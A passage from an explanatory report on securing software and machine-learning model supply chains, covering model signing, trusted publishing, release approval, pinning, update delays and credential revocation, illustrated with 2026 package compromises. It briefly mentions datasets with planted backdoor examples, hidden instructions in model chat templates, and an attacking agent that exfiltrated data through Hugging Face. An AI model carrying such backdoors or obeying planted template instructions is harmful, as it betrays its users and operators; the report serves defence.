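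Checking a large model takes time because the program has to read every byte. Assuming it reads one gigabyte per second, a 150-gigabyte model takes two and a half minutes and a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes. That delay is tolerable once per download, but not every time one of hundreds of servers starts.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes verifying a model on the graphics processors that run it, with a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until only one is left. If a program divides a terabyte into a million blocks and one block changes, it has to recompute only that block's digest and about 20 combined digests, instead of rereading the whole terabyte. The tree saves little after ordinary fine-tuning, which can change weights in nearly every block.

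Each fine-tuned or quantised copy also needs a signature of its own, from whoever made it.

### Why training is so hard to repeat

Rebuilding a model would mean repeating its training and getting exactly the same weights. Even an outsider who had the data could rarely afford this for a large model. If the original training used 10,000 processors for 30 days, each check would take 7.2 million processor-hours and cost $14.4 million at an assumed two dollars per processor-hour.

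Someone who had the data and the money to retrain the model would probably still get different weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In a format that keeps about seven digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, the answer is 1.

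Training adds up many numbers on many processors at once, and the order of addition can depend on which processor finishes first. A different order can slightly change the result, and each difference feeds into the next step, so two runs gradually diverge. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training. To reproduce a run exactly, they would also need the same processors and software versions, and would have to repeat every interruption and restart.

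A signed training record is more practical. It could contain the digests of the training data, the commit of the training code, the settings, and the digests of the finished weights. *Sentry* (2025) addresses signing datasets as well as models, which would let a developer confirm that the data going into a run matches the data somebody approved. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add information about training data and hardware to the OpenSSF format, but the version they announced in 2025 doesn't include it.

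If someone discovered that a dataset contained planted examples, investigators could search such records for every model trained on it. However, a record wouldn't prove that the training data was safe, and nobody could check its list of inputs against the weights, so users would have to trust the company or service that signed it.

Some later steps are much easier to repeat. Converting weights to another format, or quantising them without further training, usually gives the same result each time with the same version of the program. A user who has the signed original can therefore make the quantised copy again and compare the digests. This would show whether the person who made the first copy had added anything, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor already in the original.

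### Who signs and who checks

Signing is now common enough that many publishers get it with little effort. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021. PyPI, npm and Maven, the main registry for Java, have since adopted it. The total is old, and it doesn't show what share of packages are signed, because a project that releases every day produces far more signatures than one that releases once a year.

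The standard GitHub add-on for publishing to PyPI creates attestations by default. It relies on Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases from a named CI job without a stored password. PyPI (2026) reports that LiteLLM and telnyx, another package that the same attackers tampered with in March, have adopted Trusted Publishing.

Checking attestations is less automatic. pip and npm both install packages that have none. To verify npm's signatures and attestations, developers run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`. pip's `--require-hashes` option checks only digests.

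Users of container images also have to set up the checks themselves. According to LiteLLM's guide, Amazon's cloud doesn't automatically verify this type of signature when a customer starts an image. Google's cloud has a built-in check, but it needs a stored public key, so it can't verify signatures made with the short-lived keys that LiteLLM now uses. On Kubernetes, administrators can install a Sigstore program that refuses to start images without the expected signature, but they must turn it on for each group of programs they want to protect.

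Model signing is at an earlier stage. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue with the OpenSSF format, and HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking those signatures when a server downloads a model was still manual. One tool, which Red Hat includes in one of its products, adds the check automatically before a model starts, but only for programs that an administrator has labelled.

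Installers can't reject all unsigned packages, because too many existing packages would stop working. PyPI suggests a milder rule: users can remember who published earlier versions and investigate if the next one has a different publisher or no attestation. If LiteLLM's earlier releases had carried attestations, the rule would have flagged the two malicious versions in March, which the attackers uploaded with a stolen token. It would have missed the October release, which came from the usual publisher.

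## Limits on publishing, installing and stolen credentials

LiteLLM's October release would have passed many signature checks because it came from the project's usual publisher. It would have done far less harm if stolen tokens had not been enough to publish it, or if fewer machines with valuable, accessible credentials had installed it that day.

### Logins and stored tokens

Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. PyPI says it has required this since 1 January 2024. The requirement didn't prevent the first LiteLLM attack in March 2026, because a CI job can't enter a code from a phone, so LiteLLM's job published with a stored token. Techzine's *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval* reports that the attackers used the tampered Trivy scanner to steal the token from the CI machine's memory.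 They could then publish from their own computers.

Trusted publishing removes the stored token. On PyPI it works as follows:

1. The project's owner tells PyPI which repository and which CI job may publish the package.
2. When the job runs, the CI service gives it a signed identity token that names the repository and the job.
3. PyPI compares these names with the owner's settings and, if they match, issues a publishing token that lasts only minutes.
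4. The job uploads the new version.

More than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. A thief who copies a CI machine's secrets to use the next day gets no working publishing token. But malware inside the release job can use the token immediately, as it did at TanStack. An attacker who can rewrite the job's instructions doesn't have to steal a token.

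Hugging Face has looser rules. Any member can publish a model or dataset, and people can download most models without an account, Clubic reports. After the July intrusion, the company expanded its monitoring and tightened control of its network. These measures mainly protect the hub's own systems, and a thief with a stolen write token can still change a user's models without anyone's approval.

### Approval by a second person

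npm, which GitHub owns, now lets projects require a person's approval for each release. Dr. Web's *npm Staged Publishing* explains that since 22 May 2026 a CI job can upload a version to a waiting area, where it stays until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login. A project that uses trusted publishing can make npm refuse any release that skips this step. In September, projects that still rely on tokens got a similar option. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token that can upload to the waiting area but can't publish.

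The human check was still optional in late 2026, although Dr. Web presents it as compulsory for every package. npm also has tokens that bypass two-factor login so that CI jobs can publish unattended. According to The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026), GitHub planned to stop these tokens from changing passwords, maintainers and publishing settings in August 2026, and from publishing directly in January 2027. Until the second change takes effect, a thief with such a token can release a tampered version at once. The new upload-only tokens also need protection because they can move labels such as "latest", which a thief could point at an old version with a known weakness.

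In October, LiteLLM's approval step checked only that a second engineer's account had approved the release, and the attacker also held that account's token. npm requires a second factor at approval, so a stolen GitHub token would not be enough. The attacker would also need the engineer's phone or security key, or a way to trick the engineer into approving.

It also matters whether GitHub or the package registry enforces the rule. LiteLLM's attacker used an owner's GitHub token to switch off protections on GitHub, but that token couldn't have changed a rule that the registry enforced. PyPI had no such rule for LiteLLM to use. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) mentions "staged previews" as a future feature that still needs an agreed standard.

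Human approval is particularly effective against worms, because they spread by publishing releases automatically. In the hypothetical outbreak above, each tampered package led to 12 more. If every new release needed approval, the outbreak would shrink as long as maintainers approved fewer than one in 12 of the malicious ones. Most maintainers should be able to stay below that rate, since they would be asked to approve releases they hadn't planned. The 84 versions that TanStack's attacker published in six minutes would have looked very odd in an approval queue.

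A maintainer is much more likely to approve a tampered package when they are expecting that release. To catch the tampering, they would have to compare the package awaiting approval with the source code, and few people will do that for every bug fix. Approval also slows releases, which creates pressure to relax the requirement, as LiteLLM did in October.

### Pinned versions and install scripts

PyPI blames the March breaches of LiteLLM and Telnyx on a "mutable reference" to Trivy's GitHub add-on, a name that the attackers could point at new code. Pinning the add-on to a commit would have prevented its code from changing. Pinning the add-on isn't always sufficient, because it may download other programs when it runs, and those need their own pins.

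The same applies to packages installed as dependencies of other packages. SOCRadar, a security company, lists DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI among the AI tools that could bring in the tampered March version of LiteLLM through an unpinned dependency. A team that had pinned only the packages it chose directly could still have installed the malware. A lockfile with a digest for every package would have prevented this.

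Pinning a version number gives weaker protection than pinning a digest. A PyPI release can contain several files, for different operating systems and Python versions, and publishers used to be able to add files to releases that were years old. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version, and some users who had pinned that version number would have received it. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old.

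PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method. Some projects relied on adding files to old releases when a new version of Python came out, but PyPI found that only 56 of the top 15,000 packages (about 0.4%) had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release. Those projects can publish a new version instead. The rule also makes it easier to clean up after a breach, because the attacker can't have added files to a project's older releases.

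npm has restricted what happens during installation. Version 12, released on 8 July 2026, no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the developer has approved them. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, explains that npm saves these approvals in the project's settings file, so the whole team can share and review them. By default it also refuses dependencies that come directly from Git repositories or web addresses instead of the registry.

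This default would have stopped the installation script in October's tampered tensorlake release, unless the developer had approved that package's scripts. It doesn't stop malicious code in a package's normal files, which runs when a program loads the package. It also doesn't affect Python's .pth files, which the attackers used in LiteLLM and Agent Framework.

### Waiting before an update

A waiting period gives others time to discover a malicious release before it reaches the user. GitHub, quoted in SecurityWeek, says it set Dependabot's default to three days because that is longer than most of these attacks last and doesn't delay updates more than necessary.

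Some companies prefer a week. The table compares a seven-day wait with the length of several attacks:

| Attack | Time until removal or discovery | Time remaining after a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes, then 8 minutes | None |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | None |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 104 minutes on PyPI, 154 minutes for Docker images | None |
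| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | About 11 hours | None |
| xz-utils, 2024 | 34 days from version 5.6.0 | 27 days |
| Codecov, 2021 | 60 days | 53 days |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months | More than eight months |

Even a one-day wait would have outlasted all four 2026 attacks in the table. The other six days protect against attacks that take longer to discover, and figures from PyPI suggest such delays are fairly common. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The remaining 8%, at least 160 reports, took longer. These times probably start when somebody reports a package, so the malware may have been available for much longer.

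Waiting would have done little against the three older attacks. Codecov's script had no fixed versions to hold back, and a customer who always ran a week-old copy would still have run tampered ones. SUNBURST stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. The table may also make waiting look more effective than it is, because the short attacks in it are the ones that somebody noticed quickly, and it can't include attacks that are still undiscovered.

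The tool that enforces the wait also has to check the right date. In March the attackers moved old Trivy tags to malicious code, so a tool that checked only the version's age would have accepted the malicious code. PyPI has a similar but smaller gap. A publisher can still add a file to a ten-day-old release, and a tool with a seven-day wait would accept that file unless it checked the file's own upload date.

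One objection to waiting is that it delays security fixes. LiteLLM had a flaw in 2026 that let outsiders send commands to its database, and SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* reports that attackers were using it a day and a half after the announcement. A company that installed the fix seven days after the announcement would have been at risk for another five and a half days. Techzine cites a count of more than 33,000 LiteLLM installations accessible from the internet in March. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig told SC Media that in 2025 attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw, and that they now need only hours. He doesn't give a new average, and Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, but the LiteLLM case fits his claim.

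Dependabot's exemption for security updates helps only if the tool can recognize them. LiteLLM released its database fix before publishing the advisory, so for a time the fix would have looked like any other new version. The exemption also shouldn't rely on the publisher's word alone, because an attacker who has taken over a project can describe malware as an urgent fix.

Publishing a fix creates a risk, since attackers can study it to find the flaw. LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made this much faster. It plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. This should help organisations with access to the registry, but everyone else will wait longer for the fixes.

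Another objection is that if everyone waited seven days before installing a new version, nobody would run it during that week, and some problems might appear only on the eighth day. The usual reply is that security companies examine new packages without using them for real work. Several companies spotted LiteLLM's October release within six minutes, which is good evidence for this.

But the March release came to light because it disrupted Callum McMahon's computer when he ran it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Users also found the Codecov and xz-utils attacks. Automatic scanners are good at finding crude credential-stealing malware, which accounts for most recent registry malware. The objection is stronger for better-hidden attacks. A company can reduce the problem by installing new versions immediately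 on a few test machines that hold no valuable credentials.

### Limiting what malware can reach

Some tampered packages will get past all of this, so it matters what they can access on the machine. In Help Net Security, Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, advises companies to delete each build machine after its job, use credentials that expire within an hour, and block outgoing connections except to approved addresses.

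**Disposable machines** prevent malware from one build from affecting later ones. According to Techzine, the backdoor from LiteLLM's March release checked for new instructions every 50 minutes. A machine that existed for ten minutes would have been gone before the second check, though ten minutes is plenty of time to steal credentials.

**Expiring credentials** are useful to a thief for only a limited time. Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after LiteLLM's malicious October release appeared. One-hour credentials stolen while the release was still available would have expired by then. In the two other thefts Wiz traced, somebody tested the keys within half an hour, so one-hour credentials would not have helped if the thief needed only brief access. Expiry also does little if the malware can obtain replacements. Paulsen points out that a build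 machine that can request new access tokens from a cloud provider is itself a credential. Its permissions therefore need limits, so that a machine that only runs tests can't obtain a token for the production database.

**Restricting outgoing connections** can prevent stolen data from leaving. The Agent Framework malware sent everything it had collected to one address at webhook.site, a public service for receiving web requests. A build machine doesn't need to contact that site, so a list of approved addresses would have blocked the transfer. The list works less well against an attacker who uses a service the build needs, as the ARTEX agent did with Hugging Face. A company can avoid this problem by having its machines download through an internal cache that doesn't accept uploads from them.

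These limits suit AI models well, because loading a model requires no passwords and, once the files are on the machine, no internet connection. One machine can download the files and pass them to an isolated machine that loads the model. If a malicious pickle file then runs code, that code finds no cloud keys and has no direct way to send data out. It could still read users' prompts and change the model's answers.

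Running a model on an isolated machine doesn't remove a hidden instruction in its chat template. The instruction does less damage if the model can only return text, but an AI agent usually needs credentials and a network connection to be useful. The practical solution is to keep the model on the isolated machine and run the agent's actions elsewhere, with only the permissions the current task needs.

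An AI gateway is the hardest to isolate because it has to hold keys and contact outside providers. A specialist quoted by SC Media argues that companies should assess such software as strictly as they assess systems for storing secrets. Companies can also give each gateway its own keys with a spending limit, which would reduce the cost of a theft.

### Why removing the file is not enough

PyPI quarantined the first tampered Agent Framework release, but the attacker could still upload another. To prevent this, a registry can suspend all publishing for a project until its owners have replaced their credentials and checked which CI jobs may publish. The registry can do this before anyone knows how the attacker got in, which the reports on Agent Framework still don't explain. But a suspension also stops the real maintainers from releasing a clean version, and a false alarm would block releases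 from a project that was never compromised.

Stolen credentials can keep working after the victim discovers the leak. Revocation disables the old credential, and rotation replaces it with a new one. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM removed the file containing its leaked master key from public view but didn't revoke the key. The attacker used the key 136 days after the leak.

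Aqua Security, the maker of Trivy, replaced its credentials after an earlier breach, but it took several days and did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Aqua said the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets. This may be how the attacker kept the access needed to publish the tampered scanner on 19 March.

If a company keeps ten credentials in one store and replaces two a day, eight are new by the end of the fourth day. An attacker who holds one of the two old credentials, and can use it to read the store, can copy all eight replacements. Revoking the last old credential on the fifth day would then be too late. Revoking all ten at the start would prevent this, but builds and releases would stop until the new ones were ready.

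StepSecurity warned Agent Framework's users that replacing stored secrets does not cancel identity tokens a cloud service has already issued, so some access can continue. Users also have to review which outside systems their cloud accounts trust and what those systems may do.

A safe order for most victims is:

1. Disconnect the affected machine. If the malware runs when Python starts, don't run Python or pip to inspect it.
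2. Revoke every credential the machine could reach, and end any sessions that are still open.
3. Rebuild the machine from a clean image and install a version known to be safe.
4. Create new credentials and give them only to clean machines.
5. Search the logs for use of the old credentials, and remove any accounts, keys or CI jobs that the attacker added.

Shai-Hulud's "hostage token" is an exception, because the victim should remove the malware before revoking the token.

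Rebuilding a machine takes longer than deleting the malicious files, but it is much safer. IT-Administrator repeats LiteLLM's warning that a machine without the known malicious files may still be infected. The malware could have downloaded another program and then deleted itself.

Publishers have to recover too. In March, LiteLLM stopped all releases while it reviewed its systems, then published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline. LiteLLM says its staff checked the previous 20 versions by hand and that an outside company, Veria Labs, also reviewed them. These reviews gave users a safe version to return to, but they covered only the packages, and the attacker took over the new pipeline seven months later.

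### Who may publish models

Hugging Face could reduce impersonation by letting only verified members publish. The attacker behind the fake privacy filter would then have had to pass an identity check, and a banned attacker could not simply open another account. Clubic describes this option and a milder one, in which a platform examines developers' profiles before giving them access to certain functions.

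Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears that this would lead open-source AI to close itself off just as it has gained so much public support. She acknowledges that the hub has to be permissive and that a few troublemakers can spoil it for everyone else. Independent researchers and amateurs would find it harder to take part. A student or someone who needs to publish anonymously may not be able to prove who they are as easily as an established company can.

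Zach Steindler, who works on supply-chain security at GitHub, argues that platforms can improve security without shutting contributors out. Clubic gives npm as an example. GitHub tightened publishing requirements there, revoked old tokens and limited how long new ones last, but still lets newcomers publish. Solaiman cautions that not every platform can afford the monitoring that openness requires.

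Checking the person behind every new project would also take a lot of staff time. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that people created 130,000 projects on PyPI in 2025, about 356 a day. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 59 hours of work a day, and PyPI has one full-time employee for safety. Simple automatic rules can block legitimate users. PyPI says it blocked addresses from Outlook and Hotmail, two of the largest email services, until a better check for disposable addresses let it accept them again.

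Verification would not have prevented the most damaging registry attacks of 2026 either. The attackers published under the names of LiteLLM and Microsoft, genuine publishers that would have passed any identity check. Strict rules for accounts whose models already have many users would address that risk directly, for example by requiring a new second-factor check for every change. These rules would affect few publishers, most of whom could manage the extra work. Newcomers could still publish freely, and the hub could keep their models off its trending list until somebody had examined them.
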